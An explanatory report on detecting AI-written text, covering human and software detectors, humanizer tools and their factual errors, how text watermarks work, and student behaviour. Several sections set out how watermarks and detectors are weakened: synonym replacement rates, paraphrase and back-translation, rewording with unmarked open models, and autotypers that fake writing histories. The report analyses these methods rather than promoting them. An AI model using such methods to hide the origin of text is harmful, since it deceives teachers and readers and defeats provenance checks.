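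Some people detect AI text as well as the best software does. Russell and colleagues hired nine freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by AI. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half under the same headlines. Four of the freelancers did not use AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five often used AI for writing and editing, and without any training they caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. A majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles and caught all 30 disguised ones.

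The experienced readers looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic conclusions and a lack of originality. They also knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes than AI models. The inexperienced readers assumed that AI models make more, and took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

A single expert is much less reliable than the vote of all five. One of them caught none of the disguised articles, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the same batch. Each reader received $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per article. A journal could pay that for its doubtful submissions, but a school could hardly pay it for every essay. A reader's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, because the four inexperienced readers were nearly as certain as the experts, rating their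 certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, against 4.4.

Most teachers and editors have probably not been tested in this way, and other groups of readers have done badly. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters judged human-written texts 30 times, calling them AI-written 13 times, mixed 12 times and human only 5 times. The reviewers in *Confidence without consensus* could not reliably distinguish AI-written urology abstracts from real ones. The admissions officers whom Isley and colleagues tested did better than chance but far worse than commercial detectors. Given an AI essay and a human essay, they would have found the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time. If readers like these enforce a ban, people with an ordinary style risk false accusations, and moderately careful cheats are unlikely to be caught.

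### What rewriting does to prose and facts

Poor humanizers damage a text in obvious ways. Masrour and colleagues read samples from 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted the tools into three groups by quality. The best group preserved the tone and complexity of the original. The middle group kept the message but made the prose worse, and the worst group added nonsense, such as invented citations and strings of question marks mid-sentence.

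They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each humanized sample with the original AI text and choose the more fluent one. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. A rate of 50% would have meant no difference. GPT-4o may favour the kind of prose that AI models write, which would lower every humanizer's score. The comparison also tests only fluency, so it would not catch a wrong number in a fluent sentence.

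Karr and colleagues measured some changes in the text but did not assess its quality. Humanizing lengthened the abstracts from 180 to 229 words on average and reduced the share of long and academic words. Plainer vocabulary may help some readers, but abstracts are meant to be short, and many journals limit their length.

Wang and colleagues tested whether rewriting tools preserved facts. They ran 33 AI-written essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business emails, discussion posts and news articles through 11 tools, producing 363 rewrites. A program listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quotations of at least three words in each source, then checked whether each was preserved in the rewrite. Numbers could be written differently if their value stayed the same, so $1.9 billion could become 1,900 million, but quotations had to reappear word for word. Only 20 of the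 33 texts contained any such details.

Every tool altered or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of these 20 texts, depending on the tool. In the leaderboard's September round, which used different texts, the range was 19% to 50%. Pooled across the 11 tools, the rewrites changed about 90% of the quoted passages, 14% of the names and 12% of the numbers.

Changing a quotation did not always make the text false. Only 6 of the 15 quoted passages were statements by named people. The others included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion and placeholders in a cover letter template. Leaving quotations aside, the tools changed at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the texts, and 10 of the 11 tools did so in 20% or more. Most numbers and names survived, but a text that had any contained about four on average, and one wrong figure can make a news story false.

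These results measure faithfulness to the AI draft, not accuracy. An AI draft can contain invented figures, and a rewrite that drops one may be no less true. The program also misses some real errors. In one rewrite, the advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" became advice to take it easy the day before, and the program counted the 2 as kept because it also appeared elsewhere in the text. The experiment has no comparison with ordinary AI editing, so some of the damage may come from rewriting in general rather than from trying to evade detection.

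The sample is also small. For a tool that altered 35% of its texts, the true share could plausibly be between 18% and 57%, so the differences between tools mean little. No human checked the program's work. The AI assistant that wrote the program checked it first, and a second AI system agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations that the program reported in another sample. The program missed few of the alterations that either AI checker found, so errors of this size would not overturn the main result, but they could easily change a tool's count by one or two texts out of 20.

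Wang and colleagues also tested whether the tools that evade detectors best lose the most details, as expected if there is a trade-off between evasion and accuracy. Before the analysis, they decided that a rank correlation of −0.5 or stronger would support this, provided the confidence interval excluded zero. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the tools' ranking by evasion was the exact reverse of their ranking by faithfulness.) The correlation was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so it met neither condition.

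The negative sign is consistent with a trade-off, but the interval includes fairly strong trade-offs as well as none. With only 11 tools and 20 texts, the data could not settle whether there is a trade-off, so the result does not show that people can evade detectors without losing accuracy. It does count against the simple idea that a humanizer has to choose between evasion and accuracy, since the two tools that evaded detection least still altered details in 55% and 45% of their texts.

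A humanizer can preserve facts fairly well. Wang and colleagues ran four versions of an open humanizer on AI-styled rewrites of US federal agency texts, which are full of figures and names. All four versions kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. On average, about three-quarters of the humanized texts escaped the four detectors they tried, although most of those detectors were weak even on unhumanized text. But the humanizer reworded 67% to 78% of the quotations, mostly statements by named people, despite instructions to leave quotations unchanged.

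No detector flags a number that changed in the rewrite, which matters for the claim that bans reward concealment. Comparing the rewrite with the draft would reveal the change, but if the only check is whether AI wrote the text, the writer gains nothing by fixing errors, like the student in the worked example.

### What readers prefer

Removing the signs of AI from a text can improve it when those signs are also faults, as with invented references. A critic might also object to stock vocabulary, formulaic structure and a lack of originality in an article written by a person.

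The best evidence for this comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

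At first the AI models worked only from a description of the task and sample passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the results. The reported odds imply that the expert writers judged the AI passage better written only about a quarter of the time, while general readers chose it slightly more than half the time. The researchers then trained a separate version of one model on the collected books of each of 30 living authors. Pangram flagged 3% of the new passages. The expert writers preferred the AI's writing in 58% of comparisons and the general readers in 70%.

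Before the extra training, the higher a passage's detector score, the less the experts liked it. Afterwards this link largely disappeared. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the original link, and the three measures of style examined accounted for about a quarter in total. Detector scores and expert judgments therefore partly reflected the same features, but most of the overlap remains unexplained. General readers had not marked down detectable passages before the training, yet they liked the new passages more, which suggests that the training improved something besides the telltale signs.

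Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the models to reproduce an author's voice, and the low detection rate was a by-product. Masrour and colleagues built a humanizer specifically to get past their own detector, and GPT-4o preferred its output to the original AI text only 14% of the time. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that improving AI text may help it escape detection more readily than disguising it improves its quality.

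The literary result is limited because the passages were short and the human writers were paid to imitate someone else's style, which is not how most of them would produce their best work. An invented scene also can't be factually wrong in the way a news report can. The AI was much cheaper, at a median of $81 per author for enough raw text to fill a novel, against the $25,000 that one of the writers would charge, but the $81 leaves out the human work of turning short passages into a book. The link between detectability and quality may be weaker outside literature. In *Confidence without consensus*, how good urology abstracts seemed to reviewers did not track how easily the reviewers could recognize them as AI-written.

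Readers may also mark a text down because they believe AI wrote it, regardless of its quality. Isley and colleagues studied a master's programme that had forbidden AI-written essays since 2023. They scored the essays with an AI model calibrated against the ratings of five admissions officers. Scores rose sharply after ChatGPT became available, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. Substance, such as how well an essay answered the question, improved less.

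Applicants who used AI were nevertheless less likely to be admitted than similar applicants, by 1.5 percentage points for each AI-written essay, or 2.6 points after adjustment for essay quality. The programme ran no detectors, so either the officers noticed something themselves or the applicants differed in ways the data do not record. In the rating exercise, the officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues controlled for measured quality and GPTZero's classification.

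If graders lower marks on suspicion alone, a humanizer can raise an essay's mark without improving the essay. But some of the penalty may reflect real faults that the quality scores miss, such as a generic voice. Essays also counted as AI-written only if GPTZero flagged them, so well-disguised ones went into the comparison group. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving graders the same essays before and after humanizing, with no hint of which was which, and asking them to guess the origin only after marking, but none of these studies did that.

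So disguising AI text can also make it more enjoyable to read, especially for expert readers of literary prose. But it tends to make the text less accurate, since most humanizers distort some facts and removing clichés doesn't correct any. Making the disguised text more readable also doesn't make it better evidence of its author's ability. Isley and colleagues note that AI weakens the connection between admissions essays and how well applicants write unaided.

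## Tests of text watermarks against editing and paraphrase

A watermark lies in a model's choices between words that would work about equally well. Unlike a detector's verdict, it doesn't depend on the text's style, so removing clichés weakens it no more than any other rewording does, and a person who happens to write like a chatbot doesn't trigger it. It weakens as the words change, though, and test results vary widely on how much change it survives.

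### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then drawing one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the system computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text agrees with them more often than expected by chance.

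In December 2026, the French AI company Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* compared text watermarking to coin tosses generated by a secret formula. The tosses look random, but anyone with the formula can reproduce them. An ordinary coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 of the formula's tosses in a row.

The easiest scheme to understand is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and others proposed in 2023. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2024) refined and tested it. Before the model picks each token, a random number generator seeded with the preceding token or tokens marks a fixed share of the vocabulary as green. The system slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model then samples as usual. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so no word is green throughout a text.

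Checking a text doesn't require the model. The checker works out the green list again at every position, counts how often the text's token is on it, and calculates a score:

z = (G − gN) / √(g(1 − g)N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person writing without the key uses green tokens at the rate g, so the expected count in unmarked text is gN. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds gN.

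A checker who flags texts with a z-score of 4 or more will wrongly flag about 1 in 30,000 unwatermarked texts. This rate is calculated rather than measured on sample essays, so non-native speakers and people with a formal style run the same small risk as everyone else. A long quotation from watermarked text would still raise an honest writer's score.

The mark depends on places where more than one next word is plausible. Suppose the boost multiplies the odds of a green token by 7. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. Anthropic's contrasting example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99.9%, the boost lowers it only to 99.3%, even when every alternative is green and "Mathematica" is not. Facts, formulas and computer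 code therefore carry little of the mark.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, does not change the scores. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, describe it as a tournament. The model draws several candidates from its own probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once. Keyed functions assign each candidate a series of zeros and ones, and candidates with more ones tend to win. To check a text, a detector averages these values over all its tokens. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

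In a single round with two candidates, a model evenly split between "overcast" and "grey" draws two different words half the time. The winner carries a 1 three-quarters of the time when the words differ and half the time when they are the same, so the average is 0.625. If the model gives one word 99%, the average is 0.505, which leaves almost nothing to detect.

*TextSeal*, a Meta paper by Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), calls marks of this kind distortion-free because, averaged over all possible keys, the model picks each word exactly as often as it would without a mark. A green list lacks this property because the boost moves some probability from likely words to less likely ones. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people perceived no difference in quality between text with Meta's distortion-free mark and text without it. This suggests that any harm such a mark does to writing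 comes from people's attempts to remove it.

Distortion-free marks can instead make a model's answers less varied. Some always produce the same answer to the same request, because the key settles every choice. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, lets the operator decide how much of the model's randomness the mark may use up. Jiqizhixin's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives an example in which the model has written "The morning was" and gives "warm" a 30% chance of coming next and "cold" 25%. The key sorts the candidate words into small groups and shifts probability from one group to another. In the example, the chance of "warm" falls to 3% and that of "cold" rises to 49%. Other keys shift them differently, so the averages across keys stay at 30% and 25%. The more randomness the operator gives up, the easier the mark is to detect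 and the more alike the model's answers become. Detection rates for a commercial watermark therefore depend partly on how much variety the company was willing to lose.

### What editing does to the signal

Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green at each position (g = 0.5) and that a watermarked model picks a green token 70% of the time. A passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, then contains about 140 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so the z-score is 5.7, and a checker with a threshold of 4 catches the text. If someone replaces half of the tokens with ones chosen without the watermark, the 100 original tokens include about 70 green ones and the 100 new tokens about 50, for a total of 120. The z-score falls to 2.8, and the checker misses the text. With the same mixture, a text of 800 tokens has about 480 green tokens, compared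 with 400 expected by chance, so its z-score is 5.7 and the checker catches it.

This calculation works if the new words form one block, such as a paragraph that the student wrote. Scattered replacements weaken the watermark more, because the green list at each position depends on the preceding token. After a replaced token, the checker works out the wrong list, and an original token is on it only by chance. If the replacements fall at random on half of the tokens, only a quarter of the positions still have both the original token and the original token before it. The expected number of green tokens drops to 110, and z to 1.4.

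Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a formula for the length at which a weakened mark becomes detectable again. If the share of green tokens exceeds the chance rate *g* by a proportion *e*, the expected score reaches *z* after z²(1 − g)/(e²g) tokens. Because *e* is squared, a mark half as strong needs four times as much text.

| Passage | Green tokens | z at 200 tokens | Length at which z reaches 4 |
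|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70% | 5.7 | 100 tokens |
| Half replaced, in one block | 60% | 2.8 | 400 tokens |
| Half replaced, scattered | 55% | 1.4 | 1,600 tokens |

These are averages, and individual passages vary. About one in ten of the 200-token passages with a replaced block would still reach the threshold score of 4 by chance. A checker who accepted 1% false positives could lower the threshold to 2.3 and catch about 70% of the same passages.

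A watermark's designer must also choose how many preceding tokens set the list. If only one does, an outsider with enough marked text can learn the lists. Using more tokens makes the lists harder to learn but makes the mark easier to damage by editing. If the list depends on the four preceding tokens, replacing a random 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the positions intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%.

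### Test results

Kirchenbauer and colleagues were optimistic that watermarks would survive paraphrase, because people and programs that reword a text tend to reuse its names, long words and phrases, and every reused sequence keeps its part of the mark. They had GPT-3.5 and a model built for paraphrasing reword marked passages. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.999 before rewording. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for passages of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for passages of 600, even though GPT-3.5 sometimes cut the length by more than half.

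An AUC of 0.85 is less useful than it sounds for accusing people. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a checker who accepts 1% false positives will catch only about 20% of marked texts at an AUC of 0.85, and about 30% at 0.9. Current models can probably reword text more thoroughly than GPT-3.5 could.

In a more impressive test, human volunteers tried to remove the watermark from marked answers by rewording them. They weakened it considerably, but the checker could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, or 600 words, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is shorter than most term papers but longer than most abstracts, discussion posts and product reviews.

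OpenAI's figures for textGrain are much less encouraging. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company's checker found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target of 1% false positives. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", and the mark mostly disappears after rewording or translation. In a test that replaced words with synonyms, the detection rate for 400-token texts started at 92%. According to Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in China Science Daily, the rate fell to 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words and to 17% after it replaced 25%. A fall this steep would be expected if each replacement also spoils the check on several words after it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology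 "with significant limitations".

SynthID-Text looks far more robust in the study by Han and colleagues, who applied it to a small open model and tested 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens each.

| Watermark | Edit | Marked texts caught | Unmarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | None | 100% | 0% |
| SynthID-Text | 30% synonyms | 98% | 0.5% |
| SynthID-Text | 50% synonyms | 91% | 3.5% |
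| SynthID-Text | 70% synonyms | 82% | 3.5% |
| SynthID-Text | Lightest paraphrase | 92% | 16% |
| SynthID-Text | Heaviest paraphrase | 90% | 23% |
| textGrain | None | 92% | 1% (target) |
| textGrain | 10% synonyms | 66% | 1% (target) |
| textGrain | 25% synonyms | 17% | 1% (target) |

This difference more likely comes from how the researchers ran the tests than from Google's mark being several times stronger than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's own comparisons, textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches tested, including SynthID for text. Han and colleagues used a small model that continues web pages, which probably has more freedom in its choice of words than a current chatbot answering a question. Their synonyms came from a language model that filled each gap with the best-fitting word, and nothing in the procedure they describe stops it from choosing the original word. A nominal 50% substitution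 may therefore have changed much less than half of the text.

They also chose a new threshold for each kind of edit to best balance missed texts against false positives, so the share of paraphrased texts caught stays around 90% while false positives rise to 23%. Schools could not use a test that wrongly flags almost a quarter of honest students. Under the bell-curve assumption, limiting false positives to 1% would cut detection of the heaviest paraphrases to roughly a third.

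Translating a text into another language and back weakened SynthID-Text too. Han and colleagues link the damage to the quality of the translation, since a poorer translation disturbs the signal more even when it keeps the meaning. In that case, a writer who hides the watermark ends up with worse prose. A more selective attack does less harm to the prose. The United Nations University describes a 2025 technique that removes most of the watermark by changing only selected words, while keeping the meaning.

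Mixing marked text into a longer document also weakens detection, but this problem is easier to address. In the green-list example, a marked passage of 200 tokens scores 5.7 alone, but only 1.7 if a student inserts it into 2,000 tokens of their own writing and the checker tests the whole document. Han and colleagues saw the same effect with SynthID-Text, where mixing ten parts of human text with one part of marked text reduced the AUC to 0.62. The checker can counter this by searching for the stretch of the document with the highest score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted 150 marked tokens into a human passage of 600 tokens and still got an AUC above 0.95. Sander and colleagues report that their method, which looks for several marked stretches at once, still detects the AI text with high confidence when the human text is ten times as long. Searching many stretches makes a high score by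 chance more likely, so the checker has to set a stricter threshold. The search also finds only stretches that are mostly intact, so it helps little against synonyms scattered through the whole text.

Watermark detection in unedited text is still improving. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of watermarked 256-token responses at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, a higher share than SynthID-Text, textGrain or a newer version of Meta's watermark. A stronger initial signal leaves more to detect after editing, but a complete rewrite removes strong and weak watermarks alike.

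### Would a watermark deter a student?

In the essay example, honest work became the better choice once the check caught about 24% of rewritten essays, with a 1% false positive rate. Suppose a school could run the textGrain test, its students used only models that add the watermark, and their essays were as detectable as OpenAI's test passages. The test would catch 92% of essays copied unchanged and 66% of those with a tenth of the words changed, so honest work would still be the better choice. With a quarter of the words changed, it would catch only 17%, and copying and editing would be the better choice.

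But the 17% is for passages of about 300 words. If the signal grows with length as it does in the green-list example, the same editing would leave a detection rate of about two-thirds in a 1,200-word essay. Long coursework would therefore be much harder to disguise by swapping words than a 300-word passage. A humanizer that rewrites every sentence, though, changes far more than a quarter of the words, with little effort from the student. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain technical report, told Fan that the watermark mainly guards against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged, and has little effect on carefully reworked text.

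A watermark test is also less likely than a style detector to flag people who use AI only to correct their own writing. Anthropic explains that when Claude fixes grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the person's, and the corrections may be too few for the test to detect. Karr and colleagues' abstracts, which an AI model had reworked more freely, would carry much more of a watermark. Anthropic concedes that the test cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, so a rule that allows polishing but forbids AI writing needs other evidence for the cases in between.

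Watermarks give people even less reason to improve a text than style detectors do. Removing clichés to get past a detector may improve the prose. A watermark consists of choices between words that fit about equally well, so swapping them for synonyms doesn't improve the text on average, and each swap could introduce an error. Correcting an AI draft's facts and reorganizing its argument also weakens the watermark, but swapping synonyms takes less work.

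### Can anyone make a watermark that cannot be removed?

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and others that a sufficiently strong adversary can remove any watermark from a language model. They then prove that removing their own watermark has to damage quality. The two results are compatible because the second assumes a weaker adversary.

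The intuition behind the impossibility argument is that a watermark can cover only a small part of the good ways to express something, since otherwise the test would flag human writers too. A person who can tell good wording from bad and can keep rewording indefinitely should eventually reach a good version without the watermark.

Christ and colleagues put a watermark into the model itself so that it could be used with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a watermark instead works by steering the random draw of tokens, users of these models can restore the ordinary draw and lose no quality. The model's last layer has a number for each token in the vocabulary, called a bias, that makes the token more or less likely. Christ and colleagues shift each bias up or down by a small random amount and keep the list of shifts as the key. To check a text, they add up the shifts for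 all the distinct tokens in it. In ordinary text the positive and negative shifts roughly cancel, while in marked text the sum is positive and grows with length.

A user who knew the shifts could undo them exactly. The proof assumes that the user knows only the marked model and considers the original equally likely to lie in any direction from it. With tens of thousands of biases, a change in a random direction hardly ever points back towards the original. To remove the mark, the user therefore has to make a change nearly √*n* times as large as the shifts that created it, where *n* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the change has to be dozens of times as large as the shifts, which ruins the model.

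Christ and colleagues' experiments on two open models, with responses of about 300 tokens, agree with the proof. When they added random changes to the marked model, detection fell to 50% only once the quality score, assigned by another AI model, had dropped to 0 out of 100. The proof covers only users who alter just the biases in the last layer, and they leave other alterations to future work. It also doesn't cover paraphrasing by a second model, which requires no change to the marked model.

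Christ and colleagues assume that the adversary is uncertain what high-quality text looks like. They say that they cannot do without this assumption, because an adversary who knew could ignore the marked model and train another. The assumption fails when an unmarked model of similar quality is freely available. Without training anything, a user can then write with the unmarked model from the start, or use it to reword marked text, and get good text without a watermark. Such models are easy to find. Meta and Mistral both tested their marks on Qwen models, which anyone can download and run without adding a mark.

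Rewording with a model that adds its own watermark doesn't have the same effect. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark, since Claude chooses every word. Putting ChatGPT's text through Claude would therefore replace one company's mark with another's. To detect this, a checker would have to run each company's test, and the false positives would add up. Five tests with a 1% false positive rate each would flag nearly 5% of honest texts.

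Brookings, an American think tank, considers it realistic to make evasion hard enough that most AI content remains identifiable, but expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. The difficulty of evasion depends on how much worse the best unmarked model is than the marked ones. If it is much worse, people who avoid the mark end up with worse text, so the watermark penalizes concealment to some extent. If it is nearly as good, avoiding the mark only requires switching models, and the test mostly catches people who didn't know about it or didn't bother to switch.

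## Evidence from schools and universities

Schools can rarely test an essay for a watermark, so they rely on style detectors and on records of how students write. Students have faced such checks for more than three years. Most of the evidence on how they have responded comes from surveys, detection companies' records, and accounts from individual teachers and students.

### AI text that students do not hide

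Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks and an AI detector to schools and universities, has the largest set of records. It launched the detector in April 2023, and by that summer almost 98% of its client institutions had enabled it, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates for 65M Papers Illustrate Pervasiveness in Student Work* (2023). The table gives the share of submissions in which the detector rated 80% or more of the text as AI-written. The first two figures come from Turnitin (2026), and the others from Mitchell's *US students lead AI writing use, Turnitin report finds* (2026).

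| Submissions | Period | Mostly AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| All in English | April–August 2023 | 3.3% |
| All in English | October 2025–February 2026 | 14.8% |
| US higher education | October 2025–April 2026 | 19.4% |
| Australian higher education | October 2025–April 2026 | 10.2% |
| UK higher education | October 2025–April 2026 | 9.8% |

Turnitin benefits from reporting high numbers, because they suggest that schools need its products. It also replaced its detector between the two periods, so some of the increase may come from better detection. But a survey that doesn't depend on a detector found a similar rise. HEPI, a British higher-education think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026). The share who put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students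 now use AI*.

The share of obvious AI text in Turnitin's data more than quadrupled, which probably would not have happened if detection had taught most AI users to disguise their text. Many students evidently hand in AI text with no disguise, or with one that doesn't work.

Some students who use AI have no reason to hide it, because their assignments allow it. *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (Grove, 2026) describes an analysis of 31,692 syllabi from a large public university in Texas by Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at Berkeley. He found that the strict policies that followed ChatGPT's release had eased by 2025 in every discipline except the arts and humanities. Turnitin's figures don't separate assignments that allowed AI from those that banned it, so they can't show how many of the flagged texts broke a rule. They also leave out AI-written essays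 that were disguised well enough to avoid being flagged.

### How many students use humanizers

Figures on humanizer use come mainly from companies with a commercial interest. Karr and colleagues quote one humanizer's advertising, which claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026. *Do AI Humanizers Actually Work?*, a blog post by the company GradPilot, estimates that the leading humanizer gets 4–5 million visits a month, about a third of them from the United States. The 22 million may include everyone who ever tried the tool, and one person can account for many visits. Neither figure shows how many users are students or how many rewritten texts reached a teacher.

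Turnitin has claimed, in almost those words, that detection leads to concealment. It warned that humanizers were "shifting students' focus from merely using AI to actively concealing it". Kelly, in *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*, took the remark from the company's announcement of a feature to catch humanized text. The company was promoting a product and gave no numbers with the remark.

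So there is good evidence that a sizeable market exists, but hardly any on what share of students it reaches.

### From detectors to fake typing

The products are more informative than the user counts. Humanizers are designed to defeat AI detectors, and in August 2025 Turnitin responded by extending its detector to English text that a humanizer has probably modified. By then, many teachers had also begun to check documents' version histories, because a student may have pasted in 1,000 words from a chatbot if they all appear at once.

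Software companies now sell tools to get around that check too. A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), describes "autotypers", which enter AI text into a document at a human pace and add fake typos, deletions and revisions. Videos on TikTok and YouTube advertise them to college and high school students, sometimes without being labelled as ads.

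A humanizer changes the prose, for better or worse, but an autotyper leaves the essay as the chatbot wrote it and fabricates a writing history that most readers will never open. Autotypers are therefore the clearest case of checks on a text's origin creating demand for concealment without improving the writing.

Autotypers also weaken the case for process evidence. In the essay example, the student became indifferent between hiding and honest work when the effort of hiding rose from 2 units to 3. Checking version history could have added that unit if students had to retype the chatbot's essay over several evenings. With an autotyper, the added cost is mostly a subscription, and the student can be elsewhere while it runs.

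Some companies sell tools for catching AI use alongside tools for writing with AI or evading detection. The maker of a popular writing assistant offers professors a tool that checks version histories for AI use, and offers students a humanizer and a scan for phrases that might set off a detector. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that GPTZero, which began as a detector, can also write a full paper with citations in seconds. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at the writing assistant's maker, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

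Students can also buy study apps that include their own AI detector, according to an employee's notes to Turnitin's *AI in Academia & the World* (2026). The apps' advertising presents the detector as a way to challenge a teacher's accusation. The employee had such apps write and then disguise a paper. The apps' detectors rated the result 25% AI or less, while Turnitin's rated it 100%. This was an informal test by a competitor, but it fits the controlled experiments, in which detection of humanized text depended heavily on the tools involved.

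Turnitin's newest response to AI writing is Clarity, an online workspace where students write the whole assignment while the software records the process and checks for pasted text. Teachers can switch on an AI assistant that gives feedback but doesn't write the essay. A student who wants to pass off AI writing as their own now has to fake a working session in Turnitin's editor, not just a finished text.

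### Honest writers who change their prose

The models predicted that a student whose own essays often trigger the detector has a reason to disguise text that no AI wrote. Several teachers and students describe students doing this. The fullest account comes from Dadland Maye, who has taught writing at the City University of New York (CUNY) and elsewhere. Techdirt's *We’re Training Students To Write Worse To Prove They’re Not Robots* quotes Maye's article at length.

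One of Maye's students began using AI only after hearing that em dashes trigger detectors, and ran her own writing through AI tools to see how it would register. Another, whom teachers had long praised for her writing, asked a chatbot what makes instructors suspicious. A third subscribed to several AI services after a false accusation, to understand the technology behind it. One student spent hours rewording by hand original sentences that detectors had flagged. None of these students is described as using a humanizer.

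The *Times* investigation also reports that even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools that find and rewrite passages a detector might flag. Outside education, *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes people who change their vocabulary and punctuation, or add errors, so that their writing doesn't look like a chatbot's.

Techdirt's writer adds a family example. A checker on a school laptop rated a child's essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story 18% AI-written, and replacing "devoid" with "without" lowered the score to 0%. The swap did the essay little harm, but the child spent a frustrating afternoon on it and learned that plainer words are safer. The outcome also depended on the tool. Turnitin doesn't report scores below 20% because, as the company told Luckhurst in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, it wants to avoid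 unfounded accusations, so a student using its detector would not have seen the 18% score.

All of this evidence comes from people who noticed a problem and chose to write about it. Surveys have measured students' fear of being wrongly flagged but not the rewriting it leads to, and nobody has counted how many of these students go on to write worse. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 52% of 2,373 students surveyed said being accused of cheating when they had done nothing wrong was a cause of stress. Studiosity, a company that sells study support to universities, surveyed 10,330 students in several countries and found that 77% of those who use AI worry about a wrongful flag. One respondent had started avoiding certain phrases and persuasive techniques. A student in HEPI's survey who had never used AI reported "constant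 worry" about detection.

Students told Fortune (2025) that they often avoid asking teachers what a course allows because they fear the question itself might make them look like cheats. Disclosure rules fail if students have the same fear about declaring AI use. Maye stopped requiring declarations in the middle of a semester, allowed AI for research and outlining, and had students do the drafting themselves. Students then began to ask how to use the tools well. But Maye changed several things at once, and only in one instructor's classes, so the improvement can't be credited to the end of disclosure alone.

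### False accusations

The most widely cited evidence that detectors are unfair is still an early test that wrongly flagged 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. The rate for essays by native speakers was 5.1%, according to Davison (2026) in *Why universities are turning off the 'AI polygraph'*. The likely cause, according to Do (2026) in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, is that many detectors measure how predictable the wording is, and people who write carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns.

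The 61% figure does not describe detectors in general, though critics still quote it as if it did, including Goldbach (2026) in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. Isley and colleagues found no sign of such bias in GPTZero, and Do, who runs an education-technology company, cites a test that produced no false flags on 160 genuine student assignments. Neither result shows that every detector a school might use is reliable, so a university should test its own detector on work its students wrote before ChatGPT.

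Flags on current coursework can't settle whether AI detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. In a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities, these students were the heaviest AI users, with 32% using it daily and another 34% weekly, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). A detector that flagged their work more often than their classmates' could be biased, accurate, or some of both.

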